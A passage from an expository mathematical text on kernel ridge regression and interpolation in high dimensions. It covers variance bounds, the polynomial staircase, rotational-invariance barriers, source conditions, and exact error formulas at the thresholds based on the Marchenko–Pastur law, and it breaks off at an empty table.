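The proof follows the same division by degree, with inequalities in place of the approximations. For degrees above ℓ, it is enough to show that no eigenvalue of K is close to zero. We can do this with a single power t^m, where m ≥ 2ℓ + 3, because the other powers can only increase the eigenvalues of K. The diagonal entries of its matrix are of order 1. Off the diagonal, ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩/d is of order 1/√d, so its m-th power is of order d^(−m/2). A row has at most about d^(ℓ+1) such entries, and apart from logarithms they add up to at most d^(ℓ+1−m/2) ≤ d^(−1/2). The diagonal therefore dominates, and every eigenvalue of K is at least some positive constant, so multiplying by K⁻¹ lengthens a vector by no more than a constant factor. The part of k(X, x) from degrees above ℓ has n entries, each with a square of order d^(−(ℓ+1)) or smaller, so it contributes at most order n/d^(ℓ+1).

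The same argument is too crude for the low degrees, because the degree-i part of k(X, x) has squared length of order n/d^i, which grows with the sample for i ≤ ℓ. The bound holds only because K has large eigenvalues in the corresponding directions. If these eigenvalues are at least of order n/d^i, then K⁻¹ multiplies the squared length by at most order (d^i/n)², which leaves at most order d^i/n. This is largest at i = ℓ, where it is d^ℓ/n.

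Liang and colleagues need a property they call restricted lower isometry, which says that, with high probability, every nonzero eigenvalue of K_{≤i} is at least a constant times n/d^i. The smallest population eigenvalues up to degree i are of order d^(−i), which corresponds to n/d^i in a matrix built from n points, so the property keeps the sample eigenvalues from falling far below their population values. In terms of functions, no polynomial of degree at most ℓ can be nearly zero at all the training points and large elsewhere. The property must fail when n is less than p, because some nonzero polynomial of degree at most ℓ then vanishes at every training point.

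The first step in proving it is to write K_{≤ℓ} in terms of polynomial features. In two dimensions, for example,

⟨x, x′⟩² = x₁²x′₁² + 2x₁x₂x′₁x′₂ + x₂²x′₂²,

which is the inner product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same list for x′. In general K_{≤ℓ} = ΦΦᵀ, where Φ has a row for each training point and a column for each product of at most ℓ coordinates. The nonzero eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ are also those of ΦᵀΦ, whose size does not grow with n.

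These products are awkward to analyse because they overlap. For example, x₁² and x₂² both have positive means, so both contain some of the constant function. Liang and colleagues remove the overlap by applying Gram–Schmidt to the powers 1, t, t², … of a single coordinate. For a standard Gaussian coordinate, this replaces t² with (t² − 1)/√2. Products of the new polynomials in different coordinates are orthogonal. Liang and colleagues show that this change of features alters the smallest eigenvalue by at most a constant factor that depends on ℓ and the input distribution but not on d.

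It remains to show that, for every combination f of these features whose squared coefficients add up to 1, the average of f² over the training points is at least of order d^(−ℓ). The standard method bounds how far this average can be from its expected value for all f at once. Its margin of error shrinks only like 1/√n and is typically larger than d^(−ℓ), so it gives no positive lower bound.

The authors turn instead to a small-ball argument, which uses the fact that f² is never negative. A few very large values of f² can disrupt ordinary concentration, but they can only raise the average. So it is enough to show that f² is not too small at a fixed fraction of the training points. The Paley–Zygmund inequality gives

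P(f² ≥ ½E[f²]) ≥ ¼ · (E[f²])²/E[f⁴].

If f(x) is Gaussian with mean zero, E[f⁴] is 3(E[f²])², and the inequality guarantees a probability of at least 1/12, while the true value is about 0.48. Liang and colleagues prove that E[f⁴] is at most a constant times (E[f²])² for all polynomials f of degree at most ℓ, and that the constant does not depend on d. Each training point therefore has at least a fixed probability of having a reasonably large f². The probability that far fewer points than expected have a reasonably large f² falls exponentially with n.

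This argument handles one function f at a time. To cover all of them, the proof applies it to a fine grid of roughly exp(c·d^ℓ log d) coefficient vectors in about d^ℓ dimensions. The exponentially small chance of failure at each vector outweighs the number of vectors once n is well above d^ℓ log d, which is why the theorem contains a logarithm.

### Locating the peaks and valleys

If n = d^γ, the expression in the bound becomes d^(ℓ−γ) + d^(γ−ℓ−1). When γ is an integer, one term equals 1, so the bound does not shrink as d grows. Halfway between integers, at γ = ℓ + ½, both terms equal d^(−1/2) and their sum is at its lowest. The table shows the values for d = 10,000, leaving out the constant C.

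| n | γ | d^ℓ/n | n/d^(ℓ+1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 10⁵ | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 10⁶ | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10⁷ | 1.75 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10⁸ | 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With d fixed and n growing, the sum increases fivefold between one million and ten million training points. The valley at ten billion points is no deeper than the one at a million. So although C can differ between valleys, more data does not lower the bound on the error from fitted noise below order σ²/√d. The lasting benefit of a larger sample is that the interpolant fits more of the signal.

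With n fixed and d varying, the valleys lie at d = n^(1/(ℓ+½)), where the bound is of order n^(−1/(2ℓ+1)). For a million training points, the first three valleys are at dimensions of about 10,000, 250 and 52, where n^(−1/(2ℓ+1)) is about 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14, so the valleys are shallower at lower dimensions. If d stays fixed while n grows without limit, the rate of improvement drops to zero, which agrees with Rakhlin and Zhai's result for the Laplace kernel.

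Liang and colleagues varied d in this way in the simulation described in the first section. With 5,000 training points, the rule n = d^k puts the first three peaks at dimensions of about 5,000, 71 and 17. They left out the bias because the variance determines the shape of the total error when the noise is large enough.

At moderate dimensions, however, relying on the exponents alone can give badly wrong answers, because they ignore the factorial in N(d,k) ≈ d^k/k!. With d = 30, the valley between the second and third thresholds should be at n = 30^2.5 ≈ 4,930. But N(30,3) is also 4,930, so the rule puts the valley right at the next threshold. The estimate with constants from earlier in this section gives a noise cost of about 0.50σ² at n = 2,000 and 0.72σ² at n = 4,930. Using the exponents to choose n would therefore more than double the sample and increase the noise cost by over 40%. The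 predicted valley comes before the next threshold only if d exceeds ((ℓ+1)!)², which is 36 for ℓ = 2 and 576 for ℓ = 3. It is safer to calculate p/n and the spike cost from the actual counts and weights and find the sample size where they are equal. For e^t in 30 dimensions, that sample size is about 2,000.

### A matching lower bound

An upper bound that rises and falls does not prove that the variance does the same, and Liang and colleagues left this question open. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*, answered it for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. For a fixed function h with positive Taylor coefficients and n ≍ d^γ, they proved that

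variance = σ² · Θ(d^(ℓ−γ) + d^(γ−ℓ−1)).

The symbol Θ means that, with high probability, the variance lies between two constant multiples of the expression. As d grows, the variance therefore tends to zero between thresholds but stays above a positive constant at each threshold. For large enough d, it must rise and fall repeatedly as n increases.

The lower bound on the spike cost holds because the eigenvalues of K have a fixed average, so most of them cannot be large enough to suppress the noise. The cost is close to σ² times the sum of μₖ²/N(d,k) over all degrees above ℓ, multiplied by the trace of K⁻². That sum is of order d^(−(ℓ+1)), and the trace is the sum of 1/λ² over the eigenvalues λ of K. Every diagonal entry of K equals h(1), so the eigenvalues average h(1). Because 1/λ² is convex, its average is at least 1/h(1)², and the trace is at least n/h(1)². The spike cost is therefore at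 least of order σ²n/d^(ℓ+1).

For the smooth part, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that functions of degree at most ℓ are nearly uncorrelated on the sample when n is well above p. Each function then adds σ²/n to the error from fitted noise, up to a constant factor, which bounds the total from both below and above. This argument works only when γ is not an integer. At the integer thresholds, they rely on earlier exact calculations, which also give the heights of the peaks. They mention one previous work with lower bounds for interpolation in high dimension, which covered a convolutional kernel on the hypercube and a target equal to a product of coordinates.

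A peak in the variance does not always produce a peak in the excess error. The interpolant starts to learn the degree-ℓ part of the target at the same sample sizes, and the resulting fall in bias can outweigh the rise in variance.

### Beyond the sphere

The sphere is a convenient but very special distribution. *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang, 2024) gives an upper bound for inputs with independent, mean-zero, sub-Gaussian coordinates and kernels that are polynomials of finite degree L. For every ℓ below L, the bound has the same two noise terms, σ²d^ℓ/n and σ²n/d^(ℓ+1). (The paper states its rates for the root-mean-square error, so the terms appear there as square roots.) The spike term is present because the kernel has at least one degree above ℓ. The bound holds for all n from a large multiple of d^ℓ to a small multiple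 of d^(ℓ+1). Because this range does not involve the factor log d, it reaches closer to the lower threshold than the theorem of Liang and colleagues.

Gavrilopoulos and colleagues emphasise that their bound applies at a fixed d. In a theory where d tends to infinity, the target and the kernel's space change with the sample size, so it is hard to say what the interpolant converges to. But their bound requires d to be large. It must exceed (2L)^L, which is 216 for a cubic kernel and 4,096 for a quartic one. It must also exceed a constant times L^(6L)·(log n)^(2L), and L^(6L) alone is about 390 million for a cubic kernel. Unless the unstated constant is tiny, no ordinary dataset meets this second condition. The theorem is better read as evidence that the rates do not depend on the symmetry of the sphere.

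The same paper also covers kernels that skip a degree. If a kernel includes degrees ℓ and ℓ + 2 but not ℓ + 1, the spike term becomes σ²n/d^(ℓ+2), and the bound holds for n up to a small multiple of d^(ℓ+2). The bound is then lowest at n = d^(ℓ+1), where there would otherwise be a peak, and the error from fitted noise there is of order σ²/d. The drawback is that the interpolant cannot learn a degree-(ℓ+1) part of the target over this range of sample sizes.

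## Finding which part of the target is learned

The bias depends on the target, unlike the error from fitting noise. To calculate the bias, we split the target into components of each degree k and let Fₖ be the energy of the degree-k component, which is its mean square over the inputs. Components of different degrees are uncorrelated, so if a method recovers some of them exactly and misses the others, its bias is the total energy of the components it misses.

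Ghorbani and colleagues proved that kernel ridge regression behaves in this all-or-nothing way when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. If n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), then as d grows the fit recovers every component up to degree ℓ and nothing above it:

excess error → F_{ℓ+1} + F_{ℓ+2} + …

The error therefore falls in steps as n increases. It is flat between thresholds, and at each threshold it drops by the energy of one degree, possibly after a peak. This theorem covers small positive penalties. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) extended it to λ = 0, to the hypercube, and to other input distributions that meet the conditions described below.

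For an example, take d = 30 and the target

f\*(x) = 0.71x₁ + 0.57x₁x₂ + 0.49x₁x₂x₃.

On the sphere, the three terms are pure components of degrees 1, 2 and 3, with energies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The thresholds are at 31, 495 and 5,425 training points. The staircase therefore gives an excess error of 1 for sample sizes well below 31, 0.5 between 31 and 495, 0.2 between 495 and 5,425, and 0 beyond that. With 2,000 points, the interpolant should recover the linear and quadratic terms and miss the cubic one.

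### How shrinkage produces the steps

Mei and colleagues derive the staircase by comparing the interpolant with a simpler problem that has no sampling in it. Suppose we know the target f\* = Σ cᵢeᵢ exactly, but choose f to minimise

E[(f\*(x) − f(x))²] + ((λ + μ_{>ℓ})/n)·‖f‖².

The penalty includes the built-in ridge μ_{>ℓ}. If f = Σ bᵢeᵢ, then ‖f‖² = Σ bᵢ²/λᵢ, so we can minimise over each coefficient separately. The solution is

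bᵢ = cᵢ · nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + λ + μ_{>ℓ}).

Mei and colleagues proved that the actual fit approaches this function. Every coefficient shrinks towards zero by an amount that depends on its eigenvalue. For degree k, nλᵢ equals nμₖ/N(d,k), which is of order d^(γ−k). As d grows, nλᵢ tends to infinity for degrees up to ℓ, so the shrinkage factor tends to 1. For higher degrees, both tend to zero.

At d = 30, the factors are less extreme. For the kernel e^t with n = 2,000 and λ = 0, they are 0.997 for degree 1, 0.92 for degree 2 and 0.24 for degree 3. The interpolant therefore keeps about a quarter of the cubic term's amplitude, and the missing part has 0.76² ≈ 58% of the term's energy.

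If we follow Misiakiewicz and count the missed components as extra noise in the labels, they add error in the same way as the noise in the previous section. The shrinkage formula leaves out this added error. The table gives the results for the example target with noiseless labels.

| n | Staircase | Energy missed after shrinkage | Including signal fitted as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
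| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The staircase is within 0.1 of the fuller estimate in every row, partly because it omits two effects that offset each other. Partial learning of the next degree lowers the true error, and fitting the missed signal as noise raises it. Between thresholds, both effects vanish as d grows. Label noise of variance σ² adds about 0.4σ², 0.5σ² and 0.6σ² to the error in the three rows.

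### Why no other weights do better

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that changing the loss function or penalty cannot recover more of the target if the prediction has the form Σ αᵢh(⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d). Even weights αᵢ chosen with knowledge of f\* cannot recover the components above degree ℓ.

This is because the degree-k part of any such prediction is a combination of n functions, one for each training point, and so lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The space of all degree-k components has N(d,k) dimensions. Since the inputs are uniform and the kernel treats all directions alike, by symmetry the smaller space captures on average at most a fraction n/N(d,k) of the target's degree-k energy Fₖ. With 2,000 points in 30 dimensions, that is 41% of the cubic energy, so the error in the example is at least 0.59 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12 on average, whatever the weights.

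The limit applies even to very simple functions. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on a single coordinate but is almost purely cubic. No rotation-invariant kernel can predict it better than a constant does until n approaches the third threshold. In 784 dimensions, this is about 80 million training points. (Some neural networks trained by gradient descent need far fewer for functions of one direction.)

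These results hold for each individual target. Classical theory instead bounds the worst error over a class of smooth functions, and these bounds typically guarantee a small error only when the sample size grows exponentially with d.

### Conditions for the staircase

The shrinkage formula treats averages over the sample as if they were averages over the distribution. Mei and colleagues justify this with a condition called hypercontractivity. For any function g built from the leading eigenfunctions, and any whole number q, it requires

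E[g^(2q)] ≤ C·(E[g²])^q,

where C can depend on q but not on d. The condition rules out functions that are large on a few inputs and negligible elsewhere. For example, a function equal to 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a mean square of 1, but its fourth moment is 10,000. A sample of 2,000 points has an 82% chance of containing none of the inputs where it is nonzero, and the interpolant could then learn nothing about it. Low-degree polynomials on the sphere and the hypercube do not behave like this. On the hypercube, a classical inequality gives E[g⁴] ≤ 9^ℓ·(E[g²])² for polynomials of degree at most ℓ, in any dimension. The fourth-moment bound in the previous section's small-ball argument is a condition of the same kind.

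Mei and colleagues also assume that the high-degree part of k(x, x), and therefore the built-in ridge, is nearly the same at every training point. On the sphere, the high-degree part is exactly the same at every point.

Hypercontractivity makes the shrinkage formula accurate, and a spectral gap turns shrinkage into clean steps. On the sphere the gap condition is

N(d,ℓ)·μ_{>ℓ}/μ_ℓ ≪ n ≪ N(d,ℓ+1)·μ_{>ℓ}/μ_{ℓ+1}.

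With λ = 0, the two outer quantities are the sample sizes at which the formula gives a factor of ½ for degrees ℓ and ℓ + 1. For e^t at d = 30 and ℓ = 2, they are about 185 and 6,280. A sample of 2,000 is about a third of the upper limit, so the interpolant already learns some of the cubic term.

The theorem for kernels holds without the gap. Some eigenvalues can be comparable to μ_{>ℓ}/n, which can happen when the kernel gives one degree very little weight, and the fit then partly recovers the corresponding components. However, the theorem requires far fewer such components than training points. It does not apply on the sphere at n ≍ d^ℓ, because the number of partly learned functions is then comparable to n.

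Mei and colleagues also studied an approximation that practitioners use to save computation, in which N random features replace the kernel. The staircase then depends on the smaller of n and N. If N is much larger than n, the error is the same as for the exact kernel, and adding more features does not change it. If N is much smaller than n, the number of features limits what can be learned, and extra data does not help. They illustrated this with noiseless labels at d = 50 and a target with energies of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in degrees 1 to 4. The smallest-norm fit still had a clearly positive error when n and N were both near d³ = 125,000, as expected, because learning the degree-4 component requires both to be well above d⁴.

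### The objection: only low-degree polynomials

The staircase seems to conflict with Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai's proof that the interpolant's total error can vanish for a large class of targets. In *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021) concluded that the limit to low degrees comes from the kernel's rotational invariance, not from the sphere. A kernel is rotationally invariant whenever k(x, x′) depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and their inner product, as it does for the Gaussian, Laplace and inner-product kernels.

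Their theorem covers inputs made by mixing independent coordinates, including Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix. It replaces d with an effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If n ≍ d^γ for this effective d and the target is bounded, the bias is at least the error of the best polynomial of degree 2⌊2γ⌋, where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. If the inputs are projected onto a sphere, the degree is ⌊2γ⌋. These bounds hold even with noiseless labels or a ridge.

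The proof again relies on the scaled inner products ⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d being of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. If their powers above some degree m are smaller than 1/n, the sum of those terms over all n training points vanishes in the limit, and the prediction is a polynomial of degree m. This requires d^((m+1)/2) to exceed n, which gives a cutoff near 2γ. The true cutoff on the sphere is ⌊γ⌋, because contributions from different training points have different signs and largely cancel. At γ = 1.5, the general bound allows polynomials of degree 6, the bound for projected inputs allows degree 3, and the staircase allows only degree 1. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose. It shows that a barrier exists for many distributions but does not locate it.

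Simulations by Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the barrier is about as low as on the sphere. They fitted a Laplace kernel to noiseless values of 2x₁² and 2x₁³ and increased the dimension at a fixed sample size. The bias rose in steps, and at high dimension the interpolant did no better than the best linear function, which leaves 40% of the energy of 2x₁³ unlearned when the inputs are Gaussian. Changing the bandwidth did not remove the barrier, and they proved that it persists for Laplace-type kernels even as the bandwidth tends to infinity.

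One remedy is to remove irrelevant inputs. Donhauser and colleagues studied a synthetic problem with 500 training points and a target that depended on eight coordinates. The bias fell as they added the relevant coordinates and rose as they added irrelevant ones. Test error followed the same U-shape on a housing dataset with 372 sales and 107 features, where ridge regression and interpolation had nearly identical errors. They took this to mean that bias was the main problem, but adding a ridge would also make little difference if the built-in ridge were already about right.

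Donhauser and colleagues also explain the apparent conflict with the earlier results, which assume that the target's norm stays bounded as d grows. Even f\*(x) = x₁ violates this assumption. Its eigenvalue is μ₁/d, so its squared norm is d/μ₁, which grows without limit. For e^t at d = 30, the squared norm is about 30.

### The reply: smoother targets

The barrier prevents the error from vanishing only if the target has substantial energy above degree ℓ. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic for smoother targets, and measure smoothness with a source condition. A target f\* = Σ cᵢeᵢ satisfies the condition with exponent s if

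Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ^s ≤ R,

where R does not grow with d. At s = 0 the condition only limits the target's total energy, and at s = 1 it limits the norm. The targets in the bias theorem of Liang and colleagues satisfy it with s = 2. Because the eigenvalues for degree k are of order d^(−k), the condition forces Fₖ to be at most of order d^(−ks). The energy above degree ℓ is then at most of order d^(−(ℓ+1)s), which vanishes for every s > 0.

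To obtain matching lower bounds, Zhang and colleagues also assume that F_ℓ and F_{ℓ+1} are as large as the condition allows, up to constants, and that the total energy up to degree ℓ does not vanish. For inputs on the sphere and γ not an integer, they proved that

bias = Θ(d^(−(ℓ+1)s) + d^((2−s̃)ℓ−2γ)), with s̃ = min(s, 2).

The term d^(−(ℓ+1)s) is the energy above degree ℓ, which the interpolant misses. The other term comes from shrinkage of the coefficients at the degrees it learns. At degree k, the missing fraction of each coefficient is of order d^(k−γ). Squaring this and multiplying by the energy d^(−ks) gives d^((2−s)k−2γ), which is largest at k = ℓ if s < 2 and at k = 0 if s > 2.

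The shrinkage term is always smaller than the cost of fitted noise, so it drops out of the total:

excess error = Θ(d^(ℓ−γ) + d^(γ−ℓ−1) + d^(−(ℓ+1)s)).

The first two terms are the variance from the previous section. At s = 0 the last term is constant, which is the polynomial barrier. For any s > 0 the whole error tends to zero between thresholds.

However, the source condition restricts low degrees as well as high ones. It requires F₁ to be at most of order d^(−s). The function x₁ has F₁ = 1 in every dimension, so it fails the condition for every s > 0. Any sequence of targets that satisfies the condition with s > 0 approaches a constant function as d grows. Donhauser and colleagues suspected that source conditions would fail in high dimension, and they were right for fixed functions of a few coordinates. The reply therefore works best in a weaker form based on the staircase theorem, which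 already implies that the error vanishes between thresholds whenever the energy above degree ℓ vanishes, however much energy the lower degrees have. The source condition adds a rate at which the error vanishes.

### Where interpolation is optimal

Zhang and colleagues used these rates to determine when interpolation matches the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over all targets satisfying the source condition. Interpolation is inconsistent, meaning that its error does not vanish, if s = 0 or γ is an integer. Otherwise, it is optimal when s is at most a threshold Γ(γ) and sub-optimal when s is larger.

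| Range of γ | Γ(γ) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | no limit |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 − γ |
| ℓ to ℓ + 0.5, for ℓ ≥ 1 | (γ − ℓ)/ℓ |
| ℓ + 0.5 to ℓ + 1, for ℓ ≥ 1 | (ℓ + 1 − γ)/(ℓ + 1) |

We can recover the limits on s by asking which errors another method could avoid. Just above a threshold, the main error from noise is d^(ℓ−γ), which comes from estimating the degree-ℓ coefficients. Estimating them is worthwhile only if the degree-ℓ energy, d^(−ℓs), is at least as large, which requires s ≤ (γ − ℓ)/ℓ. In the upper half of the interval, the main error from noise is d^(γ−ℓ−1), which comes from the spikes. A method that does not interpolate can avoid this error, so interpolation is optimal only if the missed signal is at least as large, which requires s ≤ (ℓ + 1 − γ)/(ℓ + 1). When γ is above 0.5, the limit on s never exceeds 0.5, and it tends to zero as γ grows. Interpolation is therefore optimal mainly for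 rough targets, where the error from missed signal is at least as large as the error from fitting noise.

For γ = 1.2, we have ℓ = 1 and Γ = 0.2. The table compares a rough target (s = 0.1) with a smooth one (s = 1). The last row is for a method that always predicts the average training label.

| Source of error | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the smooth part | d^(−0.2) | d^(−0.2) |
| Noise in the spikes | d^(−0.8) | d^(−0.8) |
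| Signal above degree 1 | d^(−0.2) | d^(−2) |
| Interpolant's total error | d^(−0.2) | d^(−0.2) |
| Minimax rate | d^(−0.2) | d^(−1) |
| Average label | d^(−0.1) | d^(−1) |

At s = 0.1, the missed signal is as large as the error from fitted noise, and no method can improve the rate by more than an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. At s = 1, the missed signal is negligible and nearly all the error comes from fitted noise. The interpolant estimates d linear coefficients whose total energy is of order 1/d, which adds far more noise than the signal it recovers. A large enough penalty would suppress those coefficients. With d = 1,000, about 4,000 training points and σ² = 1, the rates (without their constants) give an error of 0.25 for the interpolant and 0.001 for always predicting the average label.

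## Calculating the exact error at a peak

The rates in the last two sections leave out constants, so when n is close to N(d,k) they show only that the variance is of order σ². That could mean 0.2σ², which is often tolerable, or 10σ², which would ruin most fits. Misiakiewicz (2022), Xiao and colleagues (2022), and Hu and Lu (2022), in *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, each calculated the limiting error exactly for inputs on a sphere. They all let n and d grow together so that n/N(d,k) tends to a fixed number ψ, the number of training points per degree-k function. For d = 30 and k = 2 there are 464 such functions, so ψ = 1 means 464 training points.

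### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Near the threshold for degree k, the kernel matrix is approximately K_{<k} + μₖ𝐐ₖ + μ_{>k}I. The difficult part is 𝐐ₖ. Misiakiewicz and Xiao and colleagues proved that its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a classical result about covariance matrices estimated from random data. The nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from λ₋ = (1 − √ψ)² to λ₊ = (1 + √ψ)², with density

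√((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πψx).

If ψ is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/ψ of the eigenvalues are zero, because the rank of 𝐐ₖ cannot exceed N(d,k).

At ψ = ¼ the eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25. At ψ = 4, three quarters of them are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9. The interval containing the nonzero eigenvalues reaches zero only at ψ = 1. At this ratio the density grows like 1/(π√x) as x approaches zero, and about 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01. The sample contains very little information about the corresponding combinations of degree-k functions, so an exact fit magnifies the noise when it estimates them.

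### Why the dependence between entries does little harm

The textbook version of the law assumes a data table with independent entries, but the entries within each row of the table behind 𝐐ₖ are only uncorrelated. Each row lists the values of all N(d,k) functions at one training point. With d = 30 and k = 3, the point's 30 coordinates determine all 4,930 values in the row.

Misiakiewicz gives a counterexample on the hypercube. It multiplies each degree-k product of the first d − 1 coordinates by (x_d − 1)/√2, where x_d is the last coordinate. The new functions are still uncorrelated with mean square 1, but they are all zero whenever x_d = 1. About half the training points therefore have a row of zeros, and the law fails.

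What the law does require is a condition on whole rows. As Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices*, recount, Bai and Zhou showed that a certain quadratic form only has to be nearly constant. Write Y(x) for the row belonging to input x, and N for N(d,k). For every symmetric matrix A with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, the condition is

Y(x)ᵀAY(x)/N − tr(A)/N → 0.

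A short calculation shows why this is sufficient. Let r be the average of 1/(x + ζ) over the eigenvalues x of 𝐐ₖ, for some ζ > 0. It is also the average diagonal entry of (𝐐ₖ + ζI)⁻¹. By the standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks, the i-th diagonal entry is 1/(ζ + q), where

q = Y(xᵢ)ᵀAY(xᵢ)/N, A = ζ(ZᵀZ/N + ζI)⁻¹,

and Z is the table with row i removed. The matrix A depends only on the other training points, so the condition allows us to replace q by tr(A)/N, which is close to 1 − ψ + ψζr. Every diagonal entry is then nearly the same, and

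1/r = ζ + 1 − ψ + ψζr.

This quadratic equation determines r for every ζ, and these values of r determine the distribution of the eigenvalues. The calculation depends on a row only through q, so dependence between the row's entries doesn't affect the result as long as q hardly varies.

On the hypercube, Misiakiewicz checks the condition by counting. The variance of the quadratic form is a sum over choices of four degree-k products, and a term is nonzero only if every coordinate appears an even number of times. For k = 2, once two different products are fixed, there are only about d ways to choose the other two, out of roughly d⁴/4. For general k, the same counting bounds the variance by a quantity of order d^(k−1)/N(d,k), which is of order 1/d. The proof for the sphere is much longer, because a degree-k function on the sphere depends only approximately on a few coordinates.

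### The error formula

With the eigenvalues known, the limiting error follows by treating each group of degrees separately. As on the staircase, the interpolant learns everything below degree k and nothing above it. At degree k itself, it performs ridge regression with N(d,k) unknown coefficients and a penalty equal to the relative ridge ζₖ = (λ + μ_{>k})/μₖ. Unlearned signal again acts as noise, so the effective noise variance is σ² + F_{>k}, where F_{>k} is the target's energy above degree k. This gives

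excess error → Fₖ·B(ψ, ζₖ) + (σ² + F_{>k})·V(ψ, ζₖ) + F_{>k}.

In a direction where 𝐐ₖ has eigenvalue x, ridge regression keeps a fraction x/(x + ζ) of the true coefficient. The bias factor B is the average of the squared missing fraction, ζ²/(x + ζ)², over all N(d,k) directions. The variance factor V is ψ times the average of x/(x + ζ)² over the n eigenvalues. The term F_{>k}V is part of the bias under the first section's convention.

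Hu and Lu write the same formula for the limit in terms of different quantities. They and Misiakiewicz state it for λ > 0, while Xiao and colleagues include λ = 0. This difference is minor when μ_{>k} is positive, because the built-in ridge keeps ζₖ positive even at λ = 0.

Solving the quadratic equation for r gives both factors explicitly. With S = √((1 + ψ + ζ)² − 4ψ), they are

V = ½[(1 + ψ + ζ)/S − 1]

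B = ½[1 − ψ + ((1 − ψ)² + ζ(1 + ψ))/S].

These expressions match the earlier approximations on either side of the threshold. When ψ is small, V is close to ψ/(1 + ζ)², the error from the spikes at degree k. When ψ is large, V is close to 1/ψ = N(d,k)/n, the error from estimating the degree-k coefficients by ordinary least squares. When ζ = 0 and ψ < 1, B is 1 − ψ and V is ψ/(1 − ψ), the two terms in Nakkiran's formula for the linear model.

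At ψ = 1, S is √(ζ² + 4ζ) and the factors simplify to

V = ½[(ζ + 2)/√(ζ² + 4ζ) − 1] and B = 1/√(1 + 4/ζ).

As ζ shrinks, V grows like 1/(2√ζ) because many eigenvalues are close to zero. A direction with eigenvalue near ζ contributes about 1/(4ζ) to the average, and the share of eigenvalues that small is of order √ζ. So reducing the relative ridge by a factor of 100 makes the peak roughly ten times higher.

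The three papers place the peak of the variance at ψ = 1. Differentiating V shows that the maximum is at a slightly larger value, ψ = 1 + ζ, where V = ½[√(1 + 1/ζ) − 1]. The two positions nearly coincide when ζ is small, which is also when the peak is tall.

### The exponential kernel

For h(t) = e^t with λ = 0, the weights tend to 1/k!. The relative ridge is therefore e − 2 ≈ 0.718 at degree 1; 2(e − 2.5) ≈ 0.437 at degree 2; and 6(e − 2.667) ≈ 0.310 at degree 3. The table gives the resulting factors, with its last column explained below.

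| Degree k | ζₖ | B at ψ = 1 | V at ψ = 1 | Largest V | Signal-to-noise ratio below which a peak appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.390 | 0.238 | 0.273 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.314 | 0.375 | 0.407 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 0.268 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.74 |

Fitting the label noise adds between a quarter and a half of σ² to the error at these thresholds, whereas in the linear model the added error diverges. This added error rises with the degree because the weights of e^t fall increasingly fast, so the terms above each successive degree act as a smaller ridge. For large k, ζₖ is close to 1/k and V is about √k/2.

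Changing the bandwidth has a larger effect. For the Gaussian kernels in the second section, V at the degree-2 threshold is 0.73 when s = ½ and 0.14 when s = 2.

### When the error has a peak

As ψ increases, B falls from 1 to 0 while V rises and then falls. Whether their weighted sum has a peak depends on ζₖ and on the signal-to-noise ratio Fₖ/(σ² + F_{>k}), which is the signal being learned divided by the effective noise. If this ratio is below 1/(1 + 2ζₖ), the error rises from the start. At somewhat higher ratios it can still fall, rise and fall again. The last column of the table gives the ratio at which the curve for e^t becomes monotonic, found by comparing the slopes of B and V. At degree 1, for example, there is a peak only if the effective noise is at least 2.4 times the linear signal.

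The target of the previous section has energies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in degrees 1, 2 and 3. With the kernel e^t, its excess error is 0.5 well below the second threshold and 0.2 well above it. If the labels are noiseless, the ratio at degree 2 is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so there is no peak, and the formula gives an excess error of 0.37 at ψ = 1. With σ² = 1, the ratio drops to 0.25 and the excess error at ψ = 1 rises to 0.74, which is worse than the 0.5 from a much smaller sample.

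The error can peak even without label noise, because the unlearned part of the target can have the same effect. For example, if the labels are exact and the target has energy 0.1 in degree 2 and 0.9 in degree 3, the excess error is 1 below the second threshold. It rises to about 1.27 at ψ = 1, where the interpolant does worse than predicting zero everywhere, and then falls to 0.9.

Hu and Lu plot an example in which the three thresholds look very different. Their kernel is h(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/30, with λ = 0.0001 and σ² = 0.25. The target depends on one direction of the input, through the function g(u) = u + u² + u³/2 + u⁴/20. Expanding g in orthogonal polynomials gives energies of 6.25, 3.38, 1.5 and 0.06 in degrees 1 to 4, and the formula then gives these errors:

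| Threshold | ζₖ | Signal-to-noise ratio | V at ψ = 1 | Error below | Error at ψ = 1 | Error above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
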